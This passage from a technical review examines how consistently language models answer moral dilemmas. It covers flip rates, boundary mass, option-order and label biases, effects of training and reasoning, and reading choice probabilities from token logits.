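| Models | Number | Average likelihood of breaking the rule | Boundary mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Llama) | 4 | 0.465 | 0.157 |
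| Mistral and models built on it | 4 | 0.427 | 0.155 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 0.467 | 0.133 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 4 | 0.363 | 0.116 |
| Anthropic (Claude) | 3 | 0.335 | 0.059 |
| OpenAI (GPT) | 4 | 0.292 | 0.058 |
| All open models | 15 | 0.428 | 0.141 |
| All closed models | 7 | 0.310 | 0.058 |
| Open, under 10 billion parameters | 11 | 0.447 | 0.170 |
| Open, 10 to 100 billion | 2 | 0.328 | 0.056 |
| Open, over 100 billion | 2 | 0.428 | 0.065 |

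The gap between open and closed models comes entirely from the small open ones. The four open models with more than 10 billion parameters averaged about 0.06, the same as the closed models. Size made no visible difference among these four. The two size groups, split at 100 billion parameters, averaged 0.056 and 0.065, a difference of one dilemma. The larger group contains only two closely related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

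Small models of similar size had very different averages. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, averaged 0.065, the same as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion. Three older models with 7 billion parameters (Llama-2-7B-Chat, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat) averaged 0.275. Sauter and Schirmer group these models by the amount of text they were trained on, which was over 20 trillion tokens for Qwen3 and under 5 trillion for the older three. Newer models usually have both more training text and better training methods, so the comparison cannot show which of these matters.

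The developer averages partly reflect how many old, small models each developer had in the study. DeepSeek's average of 0.133, for example, comes from two large models at 0.065 and one older small model at about 0.27.

Llama 2's result should be read with particular caution because the model often refuses to answer, and under the same 0.5 rule as in 2023, refusals can move a dilemma into the middle band.

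### What boundary mass implies about flips

A model can have a low boundary mass and still have a high flip rate. A model with a marginal likelihood of 0.62 on every dilemma would have a boundary mass of zero, yet two of its answers to randomly chosen forms of the same dilemma would differ 47% of the time. If the marginal likelihood were 0.02 instead, the boundary mass would still be zero, but the answers would differ only 4% of the time.

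The shape of the distribution suggests that the newer models are closer to the second case. Sauter and Schirmer found that most models' likelihoods have two peaks, one near 0 and one near 1, so these models almost always follow the rule on some dilemmas and almost always break it on others. An average can make this pattern look like indecision. DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1 together broke the rule 43% of the time, but only 7 of the 108 dilemmas fell in the middle band for each model.

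A marginal likelihood near 0 or 1 tells us more about flips than one near the middle, which may result from either chance or wording. If a model breaks the rule in 2% of its answers across all six forms, it cannot do so often under any one form, so both repeat flips and wording flips must be rare. Sauter and Schirmer do not report the separate measures of chance and wording that Scherrer and colleagues used, so the repeat flip rate of the newer models is unknown.

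### Is the contrast with 2023 like for like?

Sauter and Schirmer contrast their results with the uncertainty that Scherrer and colleagues found in most models. The two surveys used the same question forms, temperature and number of answers, but they differed in several other ways that could explain part of the contrast.

The two surveys have no models in common. The 2023 survey included several models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, while the smallest in the newer survey has 4 billion. A fair test of progress would compare the seven most decisive models of 2023 with the latest models from the same developers. The published figures don't allow this, because the seven models' average entropy of 0.7 bits is compatible with any boundary mass from zero to about 0.7.

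The newer survey was probably somewhat easier because it left out the 29 dilemmas in which both actions broke the rule and the 65 in which neither did, some of which may have been the most evenly balanced. The rewording could have had a similar effect. Models in the newer survey were more willing to break a rule for a relative or friend than for a stranger, by about 5 percentage points on average, so replacing a relative with a stranger in the plain dilemma would make a model that already tends to follow the rule look slightly more decided.

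Some of the change could also come from newer models handling the question forms better. Many 2023 models gave different answers to different forms, which pulled their marginal likelihoods towards the middle. If newer models understand all three forms, their likelihoods would move towards 0 and 1 even if they changed their answers to an identical prompt just as often.

The newer models may also have seen the dilemmas before, since all except Llama 2 have training data that extends past the publication of MoralChoice. Sauter and Schirmer searched online and found no sign that discussions of the dilemmas or ready-made answers to them were widespread, so memorised answers are probably a minor factor.

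The most convincing evidence of a real change comes from the newer survey, in which old and new models answered the same dilemmas under the same conditions. Llama-2-7B-Chat had many likelihoods between 0.25 and 0.75, while those of Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.1 were concentrated near 0 or 1. In both the Llama and Qwen families, newer and larger versions tended to have lower boundary mass. Llama 2 often refused to answer, which weakens the evidence from that model but does not affect the difference between the older and newer Qwen models.

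Scherrer and colleagues published their models' answers, so one could settle much of the question without asking any model again. One could calculate the boundary mass of GPT-4 and the other 2023 models using only the dilemmas that both surveys worded the same way.

### Does preference training explain the change?

Sauter and Schirmer suggest that intensive preference training makes OpenAI's and Anthropic's models so decisive by discouraging noncommittal replies. Scherrer and colleagues offered a similar explanation in 2023. Neither study tested its explanation by comparing the same model before and after such training.

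There is a simple mathematical reason to expect the effect. Many forms of preference training give each reply a reward, and push the model towards high-reward replies while holding it close to its original behaviour. Suppose the rewards for two actions differ by Δr, and a constant β sets how strongly the training holds the model back. At the theoretical optimum,

log-odds of the favoured action after training = log-odds before training + Δr/β,

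where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1−p)). If a model starts at an even split and Δr/β is 2, the probability of the favoured action rises from 50% to 88%, and the pairwise flip rate falls from 50% to 21%. A modest but consistent preference among raters could therefore turn an even split into a clear lean. If raters favoured following the rule in some dilemmas and breaking it in others, the result would be two peaks. Real training only approximates this optimum, however, and few people will have rated answers to dilemmas like these.

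The newer survey gives the explanation mixed support. Sauter and Schirmer list all three small models with the highest average boundary mass as having received preference training, so such training is not enough to make a model decisive. They list the training method for OpenAI's models as unknown.

Three of the models can be compared more closely because they share a base, Mistral-7B. Zephyr-7B-Beta had preference training, while OpenHermes-2.5 and Mistral-7B-Instruct learned only from example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Zephyr and OpenHermes both had lower boundary mass than Mistral-7B-Instruct. Since OpenHermes had no preference training, its greater decisiveness presumably came from the examples it learned from.

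Research on story writing also points to more than one cause. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how training narrows a model's output, using the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible ways to continue the text at each step. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, an open model with published checkpoints from each training stage, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and preference training reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, preference training had the larger effect, with a reduction of 25.6% compared with 14.9% for supervised fine-tuning. Either stage can therefore make a model's output much less varied, though a narrower range of stories does not necessarily mean firmer moral choices.

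### A 2026 model before and after extra training

In October 2026, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet published *Consistency Is Not Validity*, which included a direct before-and-after test on MoralChoice, although it used a different kind of training. They trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4 to argue better about moral conflicts, using 156 dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*. For each dilemma, Gemma wrote eight arguments from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory, then compared them in pairs and judged which was better. The training rewarded the winning arguments.

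Reversing the order of the two options changed Gemma's verdict on 14.3% of the high-ambiguity dilemmas before the training and 6.6% after it. Gemma reasoned before answering, at a temperature of 0.7, so some of these changes were probably due to chance.

These figures also set an upper limit on Gemma's repeat flip rate, because two answers to different option orders disagree at least as often, on average, as two answers to the same order. If De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues drew one answer per order and counted every change of verdict, the repeat flip rate was at most about 14% before the training and 7% after it, apart from sampling error. Both limits are well below the 31% to 35% estimated for the most decisive models of 2023, but the gap overstates the improvement because that estimate also includes flips between question templates and comes from models run at a higher temperature.

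Training made Gemma's verdicts steadier but did not improve its judgement. On a test of identifying the moral of a fable, its accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. When people described a personal conflict and asked for advice, the trained model was more likely to accept their framing, according to both its own scoring and that of a larger Gemma model. It also became less consistent when judging other people's arguments, and the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the arguments rose from 29.9% to 38.5%.

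The original Gemma also became more consistent without further training. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues included four carefully chosen examples in the prompt, reversing the options changed only 2.1% of its verdicts. Arbitrary examples also helped, lowering the figure to 4.3%. Consistency on these dilemmas can therefore depend heavily on what else is in the prompt.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) also used all 1,367 MoralChoice dilemmas, but to measure how similar two AI agents were by how often they chose the same action. Pairing a model with a second copy of itself would measure how often it changes its answer. Nobody appears to have repeated the full six-form survey on the leading models of 2026.

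### When an added detail reverses the choice

Sauter and Schirmer's "Flip Rate" measures how often a model's more likely action changes after they add a morally relevant detail, such as making the hostages the user's own family. "Reversal" is a clearer name, since the new detail may be a good reason to choose differently.

Most models became more willing to break the rule after each of the three kinds of addition, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points on average. Spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule had the largest effect overall, followed by vivid descriptions of suffering and then by personal relationships. Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead responded most to suffering and relationships.

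The effect also varied with the rule. Making the person affected a relative or friend raised the likelihood of depriving someone of pleasure by 15.7 points, while spelling out the benefits of cheating raised the likelihood of cheating by only 0.4 points. Models that generally followed the rules in the plain dilemmas shifted about as much as models that broke them more often.

Boundary mass helps to explain how often such shifts lead to reversals. If an added detail raised the likelihood of breaking the rule by exactly 10 points on every dilemma, the more likely action would change only where the likelihood started between 0.4 and 0.5. The share of reversals therefore could not exceed the boundary mass. As this suggests, models with higher boundary mass generally had more reversals.

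GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 did not fit the pattern. Both had low boundary mass but frequent reversals, so some of their individual shifts must have been much larger than 10 points. A model that changes its answer completely on one dilemma in ten and not at all on the other nine also has an average shift of 10 points. Sauter and Schirmer describe such complete changes in a dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform. Some models went from never choosing to break the rule to always choosing to once the text spelled out the harm that breaking it would prevent. A mention of "sleepless nights and anxiety" had the same effect on some GPT-4 and Claude models.

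Chance can also produce reversals near the middle of the scale. If a model's true likelihood is 0.5, an estimate from 60 answers will typically be off by up to 6 points. Asking the unaltered dilemma another 60 times would then give a different majority about half the time. A reversal is therefore better evidence of the added detail's effect if the model started with a strong preference.

Showing that the shifts are a response to moral content would also require a test that adds text of similar length and tone with no moral relevance. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not run this test. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* ran it on the high-ambiguity dilemmas with four models and found that irrelevant text moved the likelihood by 10 to 21 points on average. That study calculated likelihoods from the models' token probabilities, so the movement cannot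 be sampling noise.

The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because upward and downward shifts cancel out in the averages of 5 to 15 points but not in the other set. Since nearly all 22 models moved towards breaking the rule, the added details probably had some effect of their own. But tone alone can also push a model in a consistent direction. On low-ambiguity dilemmas, *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* found that unpleasant but irrelevant text made Llama-3.2-3B about 30 points less likely to choose the preferred action. Some of the effect of describing suffering vividly may therefore come from the unpleasant tone.

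### Switching reasoning back on

Many newer models normally reason before they answer, so Sauter and Schirmer repeated the survey with reasoning switched on for GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B. In most cases, the effects of the added details changed little. For GPT-5.1, spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule raised the likelihood of breaking it by 6.2 points with reasoning and 5.3 without. The largest difference was in Qwen3-8B, where the same addition had an effect of 11.6 points with reasoning and 17.5 without.

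On the plain dilemmas, reasoning changed the average likelihood of breaking the rule by at most 1.6 points in either model. The flip rate could still have changed much more, because increases on some dilemmas can cancel out decreases on others in the average. If reasoning moved a model's likelihood from 0.5 to 0.9 on half the dilemmas and from 0.5 to 0.1 on the rest, the average would stay at 0.5, while the pairwise flip rate would fall from 50% to 18%.

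## Flips from option order and labels when sampling is switched off

Swapping the two options in a dilemma, or the letters in front of them, can reverse a model's choice even without any randomness. If the software always takes the most probable token, an identical prompt gives an identical answer, but a swap changes the prompt and can therefore change the token probabilities.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models*, tested this on the MoralChoice dilemmas with twelve models. For ten open models, they took the option letter with the higher probability as the answer. They ran the other two, GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini-1.0-pro, at temperature zero.

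The variation that remains at temperature zero is usually small. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) collected three verdicts on each of 100 scenarios from each of ten model configurations, some at temperature zero and some at higher default temperatures. No configuration changed its verdict on more than 7 scenarios.

### Three ways to swap two options

Zhou and colleagues illustrate their method with the dilemma of the dying mother who asks her child for help. The table shows the original prompt, three rearrangements, and the choices of two imaginary models that ignore the content. One always picks the first line and the other always picks the letter A.

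| Prompt | First line | Second line | Always picks the first line | Always picks A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A. Assist | B. Refuse | Assist | Assist |
| Text swapped | A. Refuse | B. Assist | Refuse | Refuse |
| Labels swapped | B. Assist | A. Refuse | Assist | Refuse |
| Whole lines swapped | B. Refuse | A. Assist | Refuse | Assist |

The first model has position bias, meaning it tends to choose an option because of its place in the list. The second has label bias, which Zhou and colleagues call selection bias, meaning it tends to choose a particular letter. Swapping the text of the options reverses both models' choices, so it can't distinguish the two biases. Swapping only the labels reveals label bias, and swapping whole lines reveals position bias.

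Real models can have both label bias and position bias. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) found that label bias was the main problem and that position bias varied more between models and tasks.

### How often the models reversed their choice

Zhou and colleagues report consistency, the share of dilemmas on which a model chose the same action before and after a swap. The next table shows the wording flip rate, which is 100% minus consistency, for the high-ambiguity dilemmas.

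| Model | Text swapped | Labels swapped | Whole lines swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 12% | 12% | 14% |
| Gemini-1.0-pro | 14% | 11% | 12% |
| Phi-2 | 33% | 23% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 59% | 49% | 27% |
| Gemma-2b | 68% | 12% | 60% |
| Llama-2-13b | 81% | 89% | 10% |
| Average of all twelve | 48% | 42% | 25% |

Gemma-2b's answers fit the pattern of position bias, and Llama-2-13b's fit label bias. Llama-2-13b usually answered B, so its consistency was 90.0% when whole lines moved and 10.7% when only the labels moved. The twelve-model averages for the three swaps were much lower on the low-ambiguity dilemmas, at 13% to 16%.

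Larger models were not always more consistent. Llama-2-70b did about as badly as Llama-2-13b on the high-ambiguity set. But Llama-3-70b reversed its choice on only 24% of dilemmas after a text swap, compared with 67% for Llama-3-8b.

Flip rates also depended on which letters labelled the options. When Zhou and colleagues used C and D, the text-swap flip rate fell from 81% to 34% for Llama-2-13b but rose from 33% to 67% for Phi-2. A flip rate measured with one pair of letters may therefore be of little use for predicting the rate with another.

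They examined GPT-3.5-turbo more closely, adding example answers to the prompt or asking for step-by-step reasoning. The table gives its consistency.

| Labels | Ambiguity | Plain prompt | With examples | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Low | 78.3% | 97.7% | 83.8% |
| A and B | High | 53.9% | 78.9% | 59.4% |
| C and D | Low | 43.0% | 97.0% | 87.3% |
| C and D | High | 68.8% | 74.3% | 71.0% |
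| None | Low | 96.9% | 99.4% | 91.3% |
| None | High | 71.6% | 86.5% | 70.7% |

Examples helped in every case. On the easy dilemmas, the plain prompt produced less consistent answers with the labels C and D than with A and B, which Zhou and colleagues had not expected.

The rows without labels involve one swap and the others average three, so a fairer comparison uses the text swap alone. On high-ambiguity dilemmas, that swap reversed 59% of choices when the options were lettered A and B, and 28% when they had no letters. Removing the letters thus removed about half of the flips, although it also meant that the model had to copy out its chosen option instead of naming a letter.

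### Why close calls reverse

A simple model from *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* helps to explain the gap between easy and hard dilemmas. Let θ be the strength of a model's preference for one action, and m the pull of some irrelevant feature such as option order. The pull favours the action in one version of the prompt and opposes it in the other, so the probabilities of choosing the action are

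p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ + m)/s)) and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − m)/s)),

where a small s makes the choice more abrupt. With sampling switched off, the model chooses the action whenever p exceeds one half. Its choice therefore reverses whenever the pull is stronger than the preference. The same pull can leave an easy dilemma untouched and decide a hard one.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had two sizes of Gemma 4 compare 15,000 pairs of arguments in both orders. Reversing the order changed the models' preferences more often when people rated the arguments almost equally. In those cases, the smaller model's preference changed in 35.1% of pairs and the larger model's in 16.6%. Where people had the clearest preference, the figures were 22.7% and 2.6%. Sampling was on, so some of these changes were due to chance.

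A model can also give its chosen letter a high probability and still reverse its choice after a text swap. Gemma-2b's probabilities were high on both sets of dilemmas, so repeated sampling would rarely have changed its answer, but a text swap reversed 68% of its choices on the hard set. Phi-2 was less sensitive to the swap, though it gave its chosen letters much lower probabilities. At a probability of 0.6, for example, two samples would differ 48% of the time at temperature 1. Across the ten open models, Zhou and colleagues found almost no relationship between average probability and consistency (R² was below 0.01 on both sets).

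### The corrected averages

The headline results of Zhou and colleagues are an average consistency of 84.8% on low-ambiguity dilemmas and 60.7% on high-ambiguity ones. These figures include a correction for bias:

corrected consistency = average over the three swaps of τ × (1 − αD).

Here τ is the consistency measured for a swap, D combines estimates of position bias and label bias, and α sets the strength of the correction. The position bias estimate is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the label-swap consistency from the other two consistencies. The label bias estimate is calculated the same way, with the whole-line consistency in place of the label-swap consistency. For the text swap, D is the sum of the two estimates. For the label swap, it is label bias minus position bias, and for the whole-line swap, it is position bias minus label bias.

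Zhou and colleagues set α to 0.1 without deriving that value, and also tried values from 0.005 to 0.3. The choice hardly affects the main results. Their raw scores average 85.2% and 61.7%, and the correction lowers these by only 0.4 and 1.0 points. Because the correction is proportional to α, raising α to 0.3 would give about 84% and 59%.

The signs in the printed formula also seem to be wrong. Both biases reduce consistency in the text swap, so a correction should raise that score, but the formula lowers it. The formula also raises the label-swap score to adjust for position bias, even though that bias had already inflated the score. Reversing the signs would give averages of about 85.5% and 62.8%, so the gap between easy and hard dilemmas remains either way.

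A bigger problem is that the average combines swaps where a bias lowers the rate with swaps where it raises the rate. A model that always answered A would score 0%, 0% and 100%, for an average of 33%, without ever considering the dilemma. The text-swap rates are easier to interpret because they show what happens when someone lists the same two actions in the opposite order.

### Self-driving cars and newer models

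Option order can also distort conclusions about what a model prefers. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) asked models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that Takemoto's program had not balanced the order of the options. For example, the outcome that spared pets appeared as "Case 1" about three times as often as "Case 2". A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore seem to favour pets over people.

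Oh and Demberg generated 50,000 balanced dilemmas and gave them to four open models in 16 prompt forms. The forms combined eight versions of the prompt with two sets of labels, "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". The researchers swapped text or labels and also made small changes, such as adding double bars between sections. The table shows how often a model's choice differed from its choice on the original prompt with "Case" labels, and how often the model made the same choice in all 16 forms.

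| Model | Text swapped | Labels swapped | Bars added | Same in all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 65% | 25% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 78% | 10% | 12% | 0.01% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43% | 39% | 28% | 1.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 19% | 37% | 11% | 12.6% |

Oh and Demberg attribute Mistral's result to a preference for one label. Their figures suggest position bias instead, because a model that preferred one label would also have reversed its choice when the labels were swapped.

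They sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and did not repeat the original prompt, so these rates include chance. Chance alone cannot explain the 78%, because two answers drawn with the same probabilities differ at most half the time. For Llama-3.1-70B, adding bars changed 11% of choices, so repeating the prompts with and without bars would change at most 11% of choices on average. If the rate is similar for the other prompts, chance accounts for at most 11 of the 37 percentage points after a label swap.

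The format accounted for only part of the models' difficulty. When one outcome killed people and the other spared them, Llama-3.1-70B chose to spare them in over 99% of cases with the original prompt, but in only 79% when "(B)" came before "(A)". Oh and Demberg suspect that this order is rare in training data.

The model's consistency on real dilemmas depended on who was involved. Oh and Demberg compared its choices across three prompts at a time, using dilemmas whose two sides differed in one attribute. The three choices disagreed in 16% of dilemmas about people and pets, and in 70% of those about men and women, which is close to the 75% expected from choosing at random.

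More recent models still have such biases. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* collected 1.35 million answers to 20 dilemmas from ten models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in 23 configurations. It varied the question, option order and labels independently. Every configuration showed at least one bias clearly different from zero. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards the last option.

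The answer word had little effect on GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning, but the model had a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, whichever letter stood for it. Balancing order and labels would not remove that bias. Claude Opus 5's pulls were all small at maximum reasoning.

### Irrelevant stories and paraphrases

Text outside the question can also change a model's choice. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* used 60 distractors, half short stories and half images, with equal numbers of pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. In one story, the reader makes breakfast on a Saturday and opens the newspaper. The dilemma follows after the word "Later".

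The study averaged the letter probabilities over both option orders, which largely cancels any consistent bias towards one letter or position. Stories still moved the action likelihood of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B by an average of 20 to 21 points on high-ambiguity dilemmas, about twice as much as GPT-4.1's. Neutral stories had nearly as much effect as emotional ones, so on hard dilemmas the extra text seems to matter more than its emotional tone. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help.

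GPT-4.1's mean likelihood of choosing the first action changed by less than 2 points because shifts in opposite directions cancelled out. The study does not report how many choices reversed. However, a shift in this likelihood adds its square to the flip rate, so GPT-4.1's average shift of 10 to 11 points in either direction adds at least 1 percentage point, if every dilemma moved equally, and at most 11, if a few reversed completely.

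Other researchers reword the whole question. In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) generated five paraphrases of each of 10,000 moral questions and scored how similar a model's answers were in meaning. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the most consistent of the 11 models, with the highest score, 0.681. This score is not a flip rate, because two answers that recommend the same action for different reasons can still score low.

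In *Quantifying AI Psychology*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared models' actual choices on MoralChoice across question forms and again found less agreement on the high-ambiguity dilemmas.

### Measuring repeat flips alone

To measure repeat flips alone, researchers must use the same story, question template, option order, labels, preceding text (if any), model version, temperature and reasoning setting each time.

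Researchers should still test several layouts. A model with a strong bias towards one letter can look stable when that letter labels the option it prefers. In the other order, the bias works against the preference and leaves the choice close to even. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes presenting both orders as standard practice. This works well for estimating a model's average preference, but mixing the orders before counting flips makes position and label bias look like random variation.

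Suppose a model agrees to assist the dying mother with probability 0.95 when that option comes first and 0.05 when it comes second. When the options stay in the same order, two answers differ 9.5% of the time, and only this figure is a repeat flip rate. Two answers differ 90.5% of the time if the order is reversed between them, and 50% of the time if the order is random for each answer.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) can separate the effect of option order from flips that occur when the same question is repeated. It collected 21 answers to each question in one option order and 12 in the reverse order. This gives 276 same-order pairs of answers for measuring repeat flips and 252 opposite-order pairs for measuring the additional effect of order. That effect was small. The first option gained 2.1 percentage points, and 82.7% of question-and-model combinations produced the same answer all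 33 times.

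## Reading choice probabilities directly in self-driving-car dilemmas

Collecting dozens of answers to every dilemma is slow, and the resulting estimate of p can still be several points off. When a model's token probabilities are available, researchers can read p from them instead. In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025) did this for 32 open models and 9,000 dilemmas about self-driving cars.

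The dilemmas are based on the Moral Machine experiment, a survey published in 2018 in which people made 40 million choices about whom a car with failed brakes should spare. Kwon and colleagues generated 1,000 random scenarios for each of nine moral dimensions. Six concern the potential victims: their number, age, gender, fitness, social status and species (people or pets). The other three are whether the pedestrians are obeying the traffic signal, whether the car spares passengers or pedestrians, and whether it swerves or stays on course. In one scenario, the car can stay on course and kill a woman, or swerve and kill a woman, a girl and a man.

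### Getting p without sampling

The prompt asks the model to reply "Case 1" or "Case 2". Kwon and colleagues put the word "Case" at the start of the model's reply, so the next token should be "1" or "2". The model gives every possible next token a score, or logit. If the scores of "1" and "2" are l₁ and l₂, the probability of choosing Case 1 is

p = e^(l₁) / (e^(l₁) + e^(l₂)).

The value of p depends only on the difference between the two scores. If "1" scores 0.85 higher than "2", p is 0.70. The formula leaves out all other tokens, but this has little effect because "1" and "2" together received 98.4% of the probability on average.

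A single calculation gives the probability that the model would choose Case 1 at temperature 1, provided that its reply starts with "Case". This method has no sampling error. If the probability were 0.8, estimating it from repeated answers with a standard error of 1 percentage point would take 1,600 answers.

### What the forced answer leaves out

A model that has to answer at once cannot reason first, and reasoning may change its choice. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) compared 75 model configurations on similar dilemmas and found that those with extended reasoning were closer to average human preferences. In the paper's fitted equation, the gap between model and human preferences is about 30% smaller with reasoning for a model with 1 billion parameters, and about 9% smaller for one with 100 billion.

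Forcing an answer also rules out refusals, and the answer may differ from what the model would have written freely. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities often misrepresent a model's written answer, especially when the model is likely to refuse. In that case, the first token may be the start of a sentence rather than an answer choice.

Starting the model's reply with a fixed phrase reduces this problem. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) tested eight open models with and without such a phrase. On a general-knowledge test, Llama-3.1-8B's most probable first token was a valid option for 9.5% of questions without the phrase and 99.3% with it. For Phi-4, the share rose only from 10.7% to 41.2%. On Moral Stories, a set of moral questions with agreed answers, the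 phrase improved the accuracy of seven models but lowered Gemma-7B's from 77.5% to 64.3%.

The single word "Case" probably distorts answers less than a full phrase would, because the models are already asked in the prompt to begin their reply with it. But Kwon and colleagues do not compare p with how often the models choose each case when writing the whole reply themselves.

They tested no closed models, although the method works for some of them. *Beyond Sycophancy*, for example, used the token probabilities that OpenAI provides for GPT-4o and GPT-5.4.

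The paper also reports no test that gives a model the same scenario with the options in both orders, though swerving is Case 1 in some scenarios and Case 2 in others. A model that always chose "Case 1" would therefore appear completely confident in every scenario.

### Converting confidence into a flip rate

Kwon and colleagues define confidence as (2p−1)², which is 0 at an even split and 1 when the model always makes the same choice. Since (2p−1)² equals 1 − 4p(1−p),

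pairwise flip rate = 2p(1−p) = (1 − confidence) / 2.

Suppose a model chooses to continue ahead and kill the one woman with probability 0.7. Its confidence is (0.7 − 0.3)², or 0.16, and its pairwise flip rate is (1 − 0.16)/2, or 42%. Confidence can look low on this scale, since even a model that makes the same choice 90% of the time scores only 0.64.

The conversion also works for averages. If a model's average confidence over 1,000 scenarios is 0.6, its average flip rate is exactly 20%, however much the scenarios differ.

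### Differences between models and between dimensions

Confidence varied more between models on the same moral dimension than between dimensions for the same model. Most Gemma models were highly confident and the Llama models generally less so, whichever dimension the scenarios tested. A few models, such as Qwen3-0.6B, varied considerably between dimensions. The Gemma models would generally have lower repeat flip rates than the Llama models, by the formula above. The paper shows the confidence of all 32 models as circles of different sizes and colours, so calculating exact flip rates would require running its public code.

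*Beyond Sycophancy* also found large differences between models, using 78 dilemmas with answers on a seven-point scale. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave its most likely answer an average probability of about 0.69, while Qwen-3.7-Max's average was close to 1. Two answers from DeepSeek-V3.2 to the same dilemma would therefore differ between 31% and 51% of the time, depending on how the remaining probability was spread and how much the probabilities varied across dilemmas. Two from Qwen-3.7-Max would hardly ever differ. Some of DeepSeek-V3.2's changes would be only one step on the scale.

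The dilemma itself may matter more than the small differences between dimensions suggest. All nine dimensions use nearly the same text about a car with failed brakes, and each average covers 1,000 scenarios that may differ widely. On MoralChoice, where the stories vary much more, models were far steadier on low-ambiguity dilemmas than on high-ambiguity ones. The ranking of models may also not hold for other dilemmas. Llama-3.1-70B strongly favored one answer on most of the MoralChoice dilemmas that Sauter and Schirmer used, even though Llama models were generally less confident in the car dilemmas.

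Kwon and colleagues attribute the differences between models to architecture and training, but their comparison cannot separate the two because models in the same family tend to share both. It also cannot show whether the differences are specific to moral questions, because a model that gives one option a high probability on every kind of question would appear confident in these dilemmas too.

The paper also compares the models with people, who strongly preferred to save more lives but were much less decided on whether the car should swerve. Most models were about equally confident on both dimensions. The human figures are not directly comparable with the models' because they combine the choices of many people. People could split evenly even if each person always gave the same answer, whereas a model with p = 0.5 would change its answer half the time.

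### Three kinds of entropy

Kwon and colleagues also measure how much a model's choices depend on the scenario. They use the same mathematics as the MoralChoice survey, but average over scenarios instead of question forms:

- Total entropy is the entropy of the average p. It is high when the model chooses Case 1 and Case 2 about equally often overall.
- Conditional entropy is the average of the entropies for each scenario. It is high when the model's choice in a given scenario is close to random.
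- Mutual information is total entropy minus conditional entropy. It is high when knowing the scenario makes the choice much easier to predict.

The table shows three imaginary models that each face two equally common scenarios.

| p in the two scenarios | Total entropy (bits) | Conditional entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Average pairwise flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 50% |
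| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 18% |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 | 18% |

The model with p = 0.9 in one scenario and 0.1 in the other has a much higher total entropy than the model with p = 0.9 in both, but their flip rates are the same. Repeat flips depend on how random the choice is within each scenario, so conditional entropy is the relevant measure. For a given average conditional entropy, the average flip rate can vary by at most about 5 percentage points.

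### Adding noise with dropout

Kwon and colleagues used dropout in the attention layers to make the models less certain. Attention weights control how much a model draws on each earlier token. Dropout sets randomly chosen weights to zero, in this case 5% or 10% of them. Developers normally use dropout only during training, but the researchers kept it on while the models answered.

Total entropy and mutual information rose, while average conditional entropy barely changed. In the table, this is like moving from p = 0.9 in both scenarios to 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other, which leaves the flip rate at 18%. Total entropy can rise only if the average p moves closer to one half. The paper defines p by case number, so dropout may have weakened a tendency to favour "1" or "2" regardless of the scenario.

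The result does not prove that repeat flips stayed the same in every model, since rises in some could have cancelled out falls in others. Conditional entropy may also miss flips caused by dropout, which removes different weights each time. Suppose p for one scenario is 0.9 in half the runs and 0.5 in the other half. The probabilities within each run imply flip rates of 18% and 50%, or 34% on average. But p averages 0.7 over all runs, so two separate runs would give different answers 42% of the time. The paper does not describe averaging p over several dropout runs of the same scenario, so repeat flips could have become more common even though the measured conditional entropy stayed flat.

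### Closer to people on average

Kwon and colleagues also tested whether dropout brought the models' choices closer to human preferences. For this test, they used 10,000 other scenarios that mixed the nine dimensions and had the models write their answers at a temperature of 0.6 or 0.7.

The average marginal component effect measures preferences as the average change in a character's chance of being spared when one attribute changes, for instance from elderly to young. Each model has nine such effects, one for each dimension. The distance between a model and people is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their effects.

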